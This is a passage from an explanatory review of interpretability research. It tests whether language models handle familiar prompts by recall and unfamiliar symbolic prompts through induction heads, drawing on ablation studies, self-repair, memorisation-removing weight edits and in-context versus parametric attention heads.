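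In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used text even further from natural language. They drew eight random tokens, fixed four different orders for them, and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence. A token can have a different successor in each order, so a head that attended equally to everything that had followed the token before would often be wrong. All three of their main models, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, learned to predict these sequences. When the researchers removed every induction head, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

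The induction heads in this task need earlier heads to carry information about the preceding tokens. When Saanum and colleagues removed one such earlier head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. However, it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right order.

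Removing induction heads has a similar effect when a model recites a list in order. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measured how often a model, after recalling one item, recalled the next item in the list. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this probability was 0.28 with 50 induction heads removed and 0.90 with 50 random heads removed. Removing a single head had almost no effect, and the difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads appeared at about ten heads.

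All of these results agree with the part of the first prediction about unfamiliar prompts. None of the tasks has a familiar version, so the results do not test the comparison with familiar prompts. The models also have to take every answer from the prompt, so the need to copy would explain the damage just as well as unfamiliarity does.

### Ordinary labels and arbitrary labels

Crosbie and Shutova also ran a comparison much like the original one between plain and symbolised categories. They used standard classification tasks, first with the ordinary labels and then with "Foo" and "Bar" in their place. With the arbitrary labels, Llama-3-8B scored above chance on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence expresses an opinion (SUBJ) and whether a comment is hate speech (ETHOS). The figures are again percentages, with ten examples in the prompt unless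 the column gives another number.

| Task | Labels | Full model, no examples | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive/Negative | 92.4 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| SST-2 | Foo/Bar | – | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 |
| SUBJ | Yes/No | 52.6 | 74.7 | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| SUBJ | Foo/Bar | – | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 |
| ETHOS | Yes/No | 70.0 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
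| ETHOS | Foo/Bar | – | 70.3 | 51.4 | 62.3 |

SST-2 supports the first prediction well. Both versions start at about 94%, which makes the comparison fairer than one that starts from perfect scores on the plain prompts. Removing the induction heads lowers the score by 2.1 points with ordinary labels and by 23.3 points with arbitrary ones.

Crosbie and Shutova summarise the ordinary-label results differently, as a change in the benefit of examples, which is accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. SST-2 loses 113% by that measure, which makes the model look fragile on familiar prompts, but only because the benefit was so small to begin with. The examples raised the full model's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points once its induction heads were removed. Llama-3-8B can tell a good review from a bad one without examples, and it still can after the heads are removed.

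SUBJ is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. The question and labels are ordinary English, yet removing induction heads lowers accuracy by 14 points, compared with 1.5 for random heads. Llama-3-8B is close to guessing on this task without examples, so it has to learn from them what counts as a "Yes". On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, examples raise accuracy from 71.1% to 79.4%, and removing induction heads lowers it to 72.6%. This suggests that models need induction heads even for familiar prompts when the answer depends on the examples, which counts against the fourth prediction, that unfamiliarity is the deciding factor. ETHOS does not fit this explanation, though, because examples add ten points there, but removing induction heads does less harm than removing random ones.

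On RTE, InternLM2-20B depends much more on its highest-scoring induction heads when the labels are arbitrary. Removing these heads lowers accuracy from 80.1% to 61.7% with "Foo" and "Bar", but only from 87.2% to 83.6% with "Yes" and "No". On SST-2 with "Foo" and "Bar", however, removing them lowers accuracy by less than a point, so unfamiliar labels don't always make a model depend on these heads.

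### Heads that identify the task

To complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small", a model has to infer that the task is to give the opposite. Some attention heads carry this information in their output. If researchers average that output over many antonym prompts and insert it into the model while it processes a prompt without useful examples, the model still tends to give antonyms. The inserted vector is called a function vector, and the heads that produce it are called function-vector heads.

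Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they took a prompt with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer defined a task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task:

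$$\text{FV score} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y],$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ the head's output, $\bar{a}$ its average over intact prompts, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ the model's score for the right answer $y$. A high value means that this one head can restore much of what the shuffling destroyed.

Function-vector heads and induction heads are mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both function-vector score and induction score, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing enough of the top-ranked induction heads will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

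To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2% by function-vector score, and when they removed function-vector heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by induction score. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused large drops in accuracy. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

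This seems to contradict Crosbie and Shutova. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads acting as both induction and function-vector heads. That could be right, but they did not test it on Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B. The attention-knockout check does not settle the question either, because it blocks attention to the answers in the examples, which a function-vector head presumably also has to read to identify the task.

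The difference in tasks may explain as much as the overlap. In "big: small", the model learned the answer in training and needs the examples only to identify the task. With "Foo" and "Bar", the answer is arbitrary, so the model must use the examples to work out which label goes with which class. According to Yin and Steinhardt, the correct output in their tasks does not appear in the prompt, so an induction head has little to copy.

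On this reading, their result supports the first prediction, because familiar tasks survive the loss of induction heads. It also supports part of the third, since the answer has to come from the weights. But the model still uses the prompt, through a different set of heads, to select what to recall. The original experiment may not have separated reliance on these heads from reliance on induction heads. The 50 heads that Song and colleagues removed could include some function-vector heads, and losing those could explain part of the damage to symbolised classification.

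Induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads by another measure. Yin and Steinhardt took a model's loss, its average prediction error, at the 50th token of ordinary documents and subtracted its loss at the 500th to measure how much the extra text helps. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with size. Oddly, Olsson and colleagues had already found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased the difference in small models. They attributed this to the model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for the context to help with.

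*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied the exclusion method to models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Both depended more on induction heads for few-shot accuracy than a standard model did. Removing function-vector heads did more harm early in a text, but the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position over a 4,096-token context. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on how it is built and how much text there is to copy from, as well as how familiar the prompt is.

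### Two ways of copying a word

Because tokens are often only parts of words, a model can copy a word either one token at a time or by picking up the whole word's meaning and then writing it out. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads for each method. Token induction heads, the familiar kind, copy individual tokens. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of a word, where the model has usually assembled the word's meaning.

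To identify the second kind of head, they used words such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained some random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens again. They recorded each head's output just before the word would reappear and inserted it into a prompt that did not contain the word. If this raised the probability of "ax" after "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word, since a head that copies one token at a time would have raised only the probability of "w". To identify token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. Few heads ranked near the top on both measures.

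They then removed each kind of head by mean ablation. Each prompt listed ten items and began a second list that the model had to continue with matching items, such as the English translations of ten foreign words. In Llama2-7B, the results were:

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
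| Giving translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

This is a double dissociation between two kinds of copying. On longer texts, Llama2-7B with 32 token induction heads removed paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote different code that does the same thing.

The first two rows of the table closely resemble Song and colleagues' original result. Removing induction heads ruins performance on nonsense but not on ordinary words. But here the answer is in the prompt in both cases, and the model has no fact to recall. The model can still copy English words with its concept induction heads, but not random tokens, because they have no joint meaning for those heads to carry.

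The same explanation could apply to the names task. A model without token induction heads might still copy "Matthew", which is meaningful to it, but fail to copy `#$`, which has no meaning to it in that sentence. For classification, the model would still need to identify lettuce as a plant, but it could then copy the label "plant" as a word. Removing heads by prefix-matching score would leave most of this word copying intact, because the score is higher for heads that attend to the next token, and concept induction heads mostly attend further ahead.

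If this account is right, the third prediction fails for prompts like these, because the model copies the answer instead of recalling it. The fourth prediction does better, since both lists need copying but only the unfamiliar one needs token induction heads. The weights still contribute knowledge of vocabulary, because a model can copy "waxwing" as a unit only if it has learned that the three tokens form a word. But this knowledge would not supply an answer, as a memorised fact would.

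Translation falls between copying and recall, because the prompt supplies the meaning and the weights supply the translated word. Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama2-7B, concept induction heads carry the word's meaning and function-vector heads carry the output language. They took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt that translated the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese for "child". When they transferred the outputs of function-vector heads instead, the model kept the original word but changed the language.

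The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but removing token induction heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, which include many common first names. Llama2-7B could still write words in capitals after losing either kind of head, whereas Song and colleagues found that Pythia models got steadily worse at a similar task as more induction heads were removed. Differences in model, scoring and choice of heads could explain this. An obvious next step would be to remove concept induction heads, alone and together with token induction heads, on the original names and categories. If the model then failed on the plain prompts, its earlier success on them could not have come from memory.

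Asking a model questions with no supporting text tests recall more directly. *DeCoRe* (2024) disabled retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from the prompt, and compared the effect with disabling random heads. On three sets of factual questions, accuracy fell similarly in both cases. So recall doesn't seem to need copying heads in particular, as the third prediction suggests. *DeCoRe* also suggests that attention heads are not the main place where recall happens. The evidence for this is weaker, because accuracy fell strongly as more heads of either kind were disabled.

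### Why removing a head may change nothing

The evidence that familiar prompts are robust consists mostly of small or missing effects. The circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* traced in GPT-2 small best illustrates how misleading such effects can be. Its 26 heads include induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which detect the repeated name in sentences like the one about Anna, Matthew and the basketball. They also include S-inhibition heads, which then steer the name mover heads towards the other name. The induction heads rely on a previous-token head, which marks the word "and" as preceded by "Anna". At the second "Anna", an induction head finds this mark and attends to "and".

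The induction head's output here marks a position, and the model does not use it to predict the next word. To check this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. When the repeated name was in a different position in the other sentence, the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply. When the name was different but the position was the same, the drop was less than 8% of the drop from replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs.

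The duplicate-token heads supply the same pointer, but this redundancy alone would not explain why symbols are harder. In GPT-2 small, these heads also find repeats among random tokens, so they should detect a repeated `&^`. Symbols may be harder because the name mover heads, which act at the last step, copy names better than symbols, but nobody has shown this in the larger models.

The three name mover heads carry out the last step, writing the answer. Surprisingly, removing all three reduced the difference between the logits of the two names, which averages 3.56 in the intact model, by only 5%. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, had taken over. Four of them already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The others did not, and one normally seemed to follow the subject of the sentence. Someone who only removed the three heads and looked at the answers would have wrongly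 concluded that those heads hardly mattered.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of this compensation. Two heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the name movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right answer's logit less. They account for 39% of the compensation in this task. The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the name movers have already handled, and attend to it more when the name movers are removed.

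Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for such compensation, which they call self-repair, in ordinary text and across several families of models. For each head they calculated its direct effect (DE), the amount it adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced its output with one from unrelated text and measured how much the logit changed in total:

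$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. In some cases the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything else counts for more. With $S$ and $S'$ as the divisors before and after removal,

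$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, and they recommend against zero ablation, which distorts the stream's size most. Song and colleagues used zero ablation, so this effect could distort their probabilities. It could not change their accuracy scores, because multiplying all the logits by the same number does not change which of two names ranks higher.

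Self-repair may also be the wrong explanation for induction heads. Rushing and Nanda remark, anecdotally, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. This fits the large losses on random tokens, where nothing compensated for the removed heads. If other heads let the model handle plain prompts without its induction heads, they were probably already active, as the duplicate-token heads are in GPT-2 small. Either way, if the model still completes a familiar prompt after the removal, that is weak evidence that it recalled the answer.

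### Feed-forward layers also matter for copying

Large effects also need to be compared with the effect of removing random heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the single highest-scoring induction head from small models and tested them on an artificial copying task. In three models, with 125, 160 and 410 million parameters, this hurt performance more than removing any one of 24 randomly chosen heads. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from chance, although those models also have heads with very high induction scores.

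Saldaña Ulloa then removed the whole feed-forward block from the same layer as the induction head. This often did at least as much harm as removing the head. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward block and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven because a feed-forward block in that model has about sixteen times as many weights as one head, but it still shows that copying depends on more than attention. Stored facts should not help with an artificial copying task, so a model that loses a feed-forward block can fail for reasons other than lost knowledge.

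## What happens when stored knowledge is removed instead

 

Removing induction heads leaves other copying heads in place, so a correct answer to a familiar prompt after the removal does not prove that the model recalled a stored fact. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better GPT-2 small predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Removing the five heads that show the induction pattern eliminated 60.8% of this improvement, while removing thirty heads chosen from the weights alone eliminated 94.7%. The median for random groups of the same size was 1.9%. Removing the extra heads one at a time had almost no effect in most cases.

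Symbolised prompts may also be more fragile in general. Song and colleagues' random control only partly rules this out, because removing random heads does less damage overall. A double dissociation between recall and copying would be much better evidence, because one task being more fragile could not explain it.

The hypothesis is compatible with that result, but not with a double dissociation between familiar and unfamiliar prompts:

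| Prompt | Induction heads removed | Stored knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens to copy | Fails | Little change |
| The capital of Hungary is | Little change | Fails |
| Classify lettuce, ordinary labels | Little change | Fails |
| Classify lettuce, symbols as labels | Fails | Fails |

The bottom row is the relevant test of the second prediction, that losing stored knowledge harms performance on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. This prediction can only sensibly apply to unfamiliar prompts that require a stored fact, and random tokens don't require one, although they are unfamiliar.

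### Removing weights that few texts depend on

Facts are harder to delete than attention heads because they have no single location. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) avoided having to locate individual facts. They split feed-forward matrices into components, ranked these by how widely the model uses them, and deleted the least used.

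The ranking relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights shift in a given direction. For one memorised passage, curvature is high in a few directions, because a small shift along them is enough to spoil the recitation. Different passages depend on different directions, so these directions look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while the directions that most texts use stay curved. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that moving along a flat direction changes the loss for very few examples.

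Exact curvature is too expensive to compute for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. Over about 20 million tokens, they recorded the vectors $a$ entering each matrix $W$ and the gradients $g$ at its output, which measure how the loss would respond to a change there. They then computed

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}].$$

If $v_j$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, the matrix is a sum of simple components:

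$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

The curvature of each component is roughly $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit kept components in order from highest curvature to lowest until they made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the $\lambda$ values are 3 and 1 and the $\mu$ values are 4 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total of 20, so the other three are set to zero.

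The edit changed two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 32 layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Closed-book facts (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
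| Closed-book trivia (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| The same trivia with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The two trivia rows are the most useful comparison. After the edit, the model lost 13 points when it had to recall the answer and 4 when it could read the answer on the page. The open-book version was not simply easier, since the model did slightly worse with the page than without it before the edit. This is good evidence for one half of a double dissociation, but Merullo and colleagues did not test the other half by removing copying heads from the same model.

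The model also needs the deleted components for maths. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as before and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Since removing induction heads also ruins performance on GSM8K, models seem to need both kinds of component for ordinary maths problems. The deleted components may hold memorised sums, but Merullo and colleagues point out that they could instead contain precise mechanisms for calculation that few texts require.

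The main weakness of this edit as a test of the hypothesis is that it leaves the best-known facts largely intact. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering of relations from rare to common is approximate, because it comes from an earlier model trained on different data. The edited model still completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It presumably also retains the fact that lettuce is a plant, so it could pass the plain classification task even if it answered entirely from memory.

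A model can also lose the ability to recite text without losing many facts. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns which feed-forward weights to switch off to suppress chosen passages. BalancedSubnet cut recitation of training passages to 6.0% but lowered the closed-book trivia score only from 78.0% to 76.6%.

Boar Etruscan, an invented language similar to Pig Latin, is the closest task in these tests to a symbolised prompt. It is one of the logic tasks, which kept 95 to 106% of their accuracy after stored knowledge was removed. This result on an unfamiliar task seems to contradict the second prediction, but the prompt supplies the language's rules, so the task is more like copying random tokens than classifying lettuce with symbols.

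### Heads that read the prompt and heads that hold facts

Some stored knowledge is in attention heads, which the curvature edit did not change. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) separated these heads from heads that take information from the prompt. They used chat versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2.

They compared how the models answer questions with and without a supporting text. In one of their examples, the text describes Mike Tyson as a firefighter, and the model has to say what he has worked as. If it relies on the text, it answers "firefighter". Without the text, it has to recall "boxer". The researchers traced the logit of the answer backwards through the network and divided the credit among the components that had raised it. A head's score is its average credit for answers taken from such false texts minus its average credit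 for correct answers given without a text:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{text}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\big],$$

where $R_h$ is the credit that head $h$ receives. They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads. Each set is roughly 10 to 15% of a model's heads.

In Llama 3.1, removing these heads had the following effects:

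| Heads removed | Open-book questions | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | Large drop | Noticeable drop |
| Parametric | Little change | Large drop |
| Random | Almost no change | Almost no change |

In cases where a set of heads should matter most, removing all 100 heads in the set lowered performance by 44 to 69%, and removing only 20 lowered it by 14 to 64%. The researchers chose the heads using one collection of questions, but performance also dropped on TriviaQA, so the effect does not depend on that collection.

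This is close to a double dissociation, except that removing the in-context heads also harms performance on closed-book questions. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to the model still having to process the question. Some in-context heads, which they call task heads, encode what the question asks for. When they inserted these heads' outputs into the model's processing of a biography with no question attached, Llama 3.1 scored 94.75% on giving the requested detail, compared with 18% for random heads. Other in-context heads, called retrieval heads, copy text word for word. This may explain why *DeCoRe* found that disabling retrieval heads did no special harm to recall, since a model without them can still process the question.

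Recall also seems to need precise attention in early layers. In an experiment in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), spreading attention more evenly in layers 6 to 8 raised prediction error much more for factual words than for function words such as "the". Damage to a model's attention can therefore stop it from recalling a fact that is still in its feed-forward layers. Kahardipraja and colleagues did not study those layers.

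The models depend heavily on in-context heads when the answer is in the text, even though the questions and texts are in ordinary English. The difference between the two conditions is where the answer comes from, so the results do not favour familiarity as the deciding factor. This is not a direct test of the fourth prediction, that unfamiliarity decides which mechanism a model uses, because in-context heads are a broader group than induction heads.

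Kahardipraja and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the retrieval heads' outputs to detect whether an answer came from the text or the model's weights. Given one answer of each kind, it would rank them correctly at least 94% of the time in all three models. If it also works on other prompts, it could show whether a model recalls or copies "Matthew" in the plain names task.

### Why trimming feed-forward weights can improve copying

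Removing feed-forward weights can also make a model better at using its prompt. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, showed why with a small artificial task. Each sequence has its own target token, which the model can find only by looking back through the sequence. A trigger token appears repeatedly, followed half the time by the target and half the time by a noise token that is the same in every sequence. With Q as the trigger, K as the target and X as the noise, a sequence might contain

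Q K … Q X … Q K … Q

and the model has to predict what comes next. In another sequence the target might be M, but the noise would still be X.

A two-layer transformer trained on these sequences predicted the noise token about half the time, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed its second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with probability of about 0.98. The feed-forward layer had stored the general association between Q and X, while the second attention layer attended to places where the target had followed Q. Removing the feed-forward layer therefore left no stored association to compete with the copied answer.

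A mathematical analysis of a simplified model offers an explanation for why feed-forward and attention layers learn different things. After one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the feed-forward layer favours the noise token by about $\eta\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of noise. The attention layer favours it by only about $\eta\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens. The feed-forward layer therefore learns the noise first, and attention then learns to find the target.

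Pretrained models behave similarly. Chen and colleagues trimmed feed-forward matrices in Pythia-1B using LASER, which keeps only a matrix's strongest components. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. In a version of the model from partway through training, trimming raised the probability of the right name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the" on sentences like the one about Anna and Matthew.

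The benefit on harder tasks is less consistent. With one worked example in the prompt, trimming raised Microsoft Phi-3's GSM8K score from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the usual eight examples, it lowered the score from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight.

"Spain" is a stored fact, so in this case trimming removed a tendency to predict common words and left the fact in place. Trimming is therefore a poor test of the second prediction. If symbolised prompts improved after trimming, the model might still need stored facts for them, and the improvement might only reflect less competition from words like "the". The result also depends on which weights are removed, since removing a whole feed-forward block often damaged copying in the small models that Saldaña Ulloa tested.

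### Evidence for a double dissociation

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report damage in both directions, but between recall and reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions, such as the capital of France, and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles that required the model to work out the grammar of a little-known language, such as Chickasaw, from translated sentences. They then disabled the layers, heads and neurons that had responded more to one type of question than the other.

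| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random | −2% | −2% |

If the Chickasaw puzzles count as unfamiliar prompts that need stored knowledge, such as the meanings of English words, this contradicts the second prediction. But the experiment had only 30 questions of each type, so a drop of 15 percentage points is just four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions also state that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then ask which continent Paris is in. A model could recall that answer or copy it from the question, so the two question types do not separate recall from copying.

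Studies with similar designs separate other abilities. In one example from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to explain how heat ages a rubber band. Without its "language neurons", it got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Without its "physical reasoning neurons", it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) reports that making a model with half a billion parameters unlearn 15 facts improved its mathematical reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the facts might persist elsewhere in the network, and better maths would not show how unlearning affects copying.

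No published study appears to have removed stored knowledge and then tested the model on symbolised prompts, which is the experiment most needed to test the hypothesis. The curvature edit would be a reasonable tool if the task used facts that the edit removes. For example, a prompt could list past chief executives of three companies, with a symbol in place of each company's name, and ask which symbol goes with another past chief executive of one of those companies. The hypothesis predicts that the edit would harm performance on both this version and one with real company names, and that removing induction heads would mainly harm performance on the version with symbols. A third version, with each person's company stated in the prompt, would show whether the edited model had lost the facts or the ability to match people with symbols.

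## How models solve prompts built from arbitrary symbols

According to the hypothesis, models answer unfamiliar prompts by combining memorised facts with induction heads. For the two to combine, some components have to pass information to others. A shortened version of the symbolised classification task shows what that information could be:

`baseball is $#, celery is !%, volleyball is`

The right answer is `$#`, because volleyball is a sport, like baseball. As in the lettuce example, the model gets the symbol from the prompt and the category from its weights.

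An ordinary induction head cannot choose between the two symbols. At the last "is", it attends to whatever followed an earlier "is". If each pair of symbols counts as one token, there are two candidates, `$#` and `!%`, and both match equally well. The categories could break the tie:

| Step | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early layers add "sport" to the vectors for "baseball" and "volleyball", and "plant" to the vector for "celery" | Stored knowledge |
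| 2 | Attention heads carry "sport" from "baseball" to `$#`, "plant" from "celery" to `!%`, and "sport" from "volleyball" to the last "is" | Moving information within the prompt |
| 3 | A later head at the last "is" attends to the symbol with the same category | Matching |
| 4 | That head raises the logit of `$#` | Copying |

In step 3, the head compares categories where an induction head would compare tokens. If $c_t$ is the category information at the last "is" and $c_s$ the category information at a symbol, the attention score is roughly

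$$\text{score}(t,s) \approx \lambda\; c_t \cdot c_s.$$

Suppose "sport" is the vector (1, 0), "plant" is (0, 1), $\lambda$ is 5, and the last "is" holds (0.9, 0.1). The scores are 4.5 for `$#` and 0.5 for `!%`, which softmax turns into 98% and 2% of the attention. If researchers deleted the fact that volleyball is a sport, the last "is" might hold (0.5, 0.5). Each symbol would then get half the attention, and the model would do no better than chance even though its copying heads still worked.

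Song and colleagues did not trace these steps, and a real model may divide the work differently. But they and others have studied how attention heads pass information to each other on related prompts.

### A shared channel for copying

Step 3 works only if the later head can read what the earlier heads have written. In Llama2-7B, the vector at each position has 4,096 numbers, and a single head responds to only a few of the directions in that space. Song and colleagues propose that the heads involved in a task of this kind all write to and read from the same small set of directions. They call this the common bridge representation hypothesis. In its ideal form, there is a low-dimensional subspace $\mathcal{V}$ such that

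$$\mathcal{V} = \text{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \text{span}(W_{QK,k}^{\top})$$

for every relevant earlier head $j$ and later head $k$. With vectors written as columns, the earlier head writes $W_{OV,j}\,x$, so the span of $W_{OV,j}$ contains everything that head can write. The span of $W_{QK,k}^{\top}$ contains the directions to which the later head responds. If the two are the same, the later head can read everything the earlier one writes and nothing else.

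Trained weights fit this only approximately, so Song and colleagues estimated the subspace. They selected up to ten induction heads per model, stacked their query-key matrices, and used singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly the matrices respond to them. They kept the top 50 of 768 directions in GPT-2 and about 5% in the other models (200 of 4,096 in Llama2-7B).

In their first test, the researchers used prompts that contained a block of random tokens three times, and the model had to predict the third copy. Swapping query-key matrices among the induction heads lowered the probability of the right token only slightly, while replacing them with matrices from randomly chosen other heads lowered it a lot. Shuffling the output-value matrices of previous-token heads gave the same result. This suggests that induction heads don't each have a private channel to one particular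 previous-token head, because swapping should have broken that connection.

In the second test, they edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, the two edits are

$$\text{keep: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}VV^{\top}, \qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - VV^{\top}).$$

The "keep" operation multiplies a vector by $VV^{\top}$, which preserves the part inside the subspace and erases the rest. The "remove" operation erases the part inside the subspace and preserves the rest. For example, if the subspace consists of the first two coordinates, "keep" turns the vector (3, 4, 5) into (3, 4, 0), and "remove" turns it into (0, 0, 5). Across ten models, copying accuracy fell slightly under "keep" and heavily under "remove".

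The "remove" result follows partly from the method, because the directions come from the induction heads' own matrices and erasing them from those matrices largely disables the heads. The "keep" result is more informative, because 200 directions are nearly enough for copying, even though each head in Llama2-7B can respond to at most 128 directions and ten heads could therefore use up to 1,280.

These tests are good evidence that copying heads share a channel, but they don't show that stored knowledge passes through it. With random tokens, the channel has to carry only the identity of the preceding token. Song and colleagues report similar results for fuzzy copying, the names task and classification by example, but they again edited only the attention heads. Both edits left the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the stored knowledge, intact. The category "sport" might reach the last "is"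 from "volleyball" through the shared subspace or by some other route. Researchers could test this by replacing only the part of the "volleyball" vector that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the vector for a plant. If the answer changed from `$#` to `!%`, that would show that the channel carries the category.

### Heads that carry a role instead of a word

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that token copying cannot solve. Each prompt has two complete examples and an incomplete one, all made of random tokens. Without the separators, one prompt reads:

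`iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe`

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the pattern were ABB, as in other prompts, the answer would be "ixe". Neither token occurs in the two examples, so an induction head has no earlier copy to follow. Llama-3.1-70B still answers 95% of these prompts correctly.

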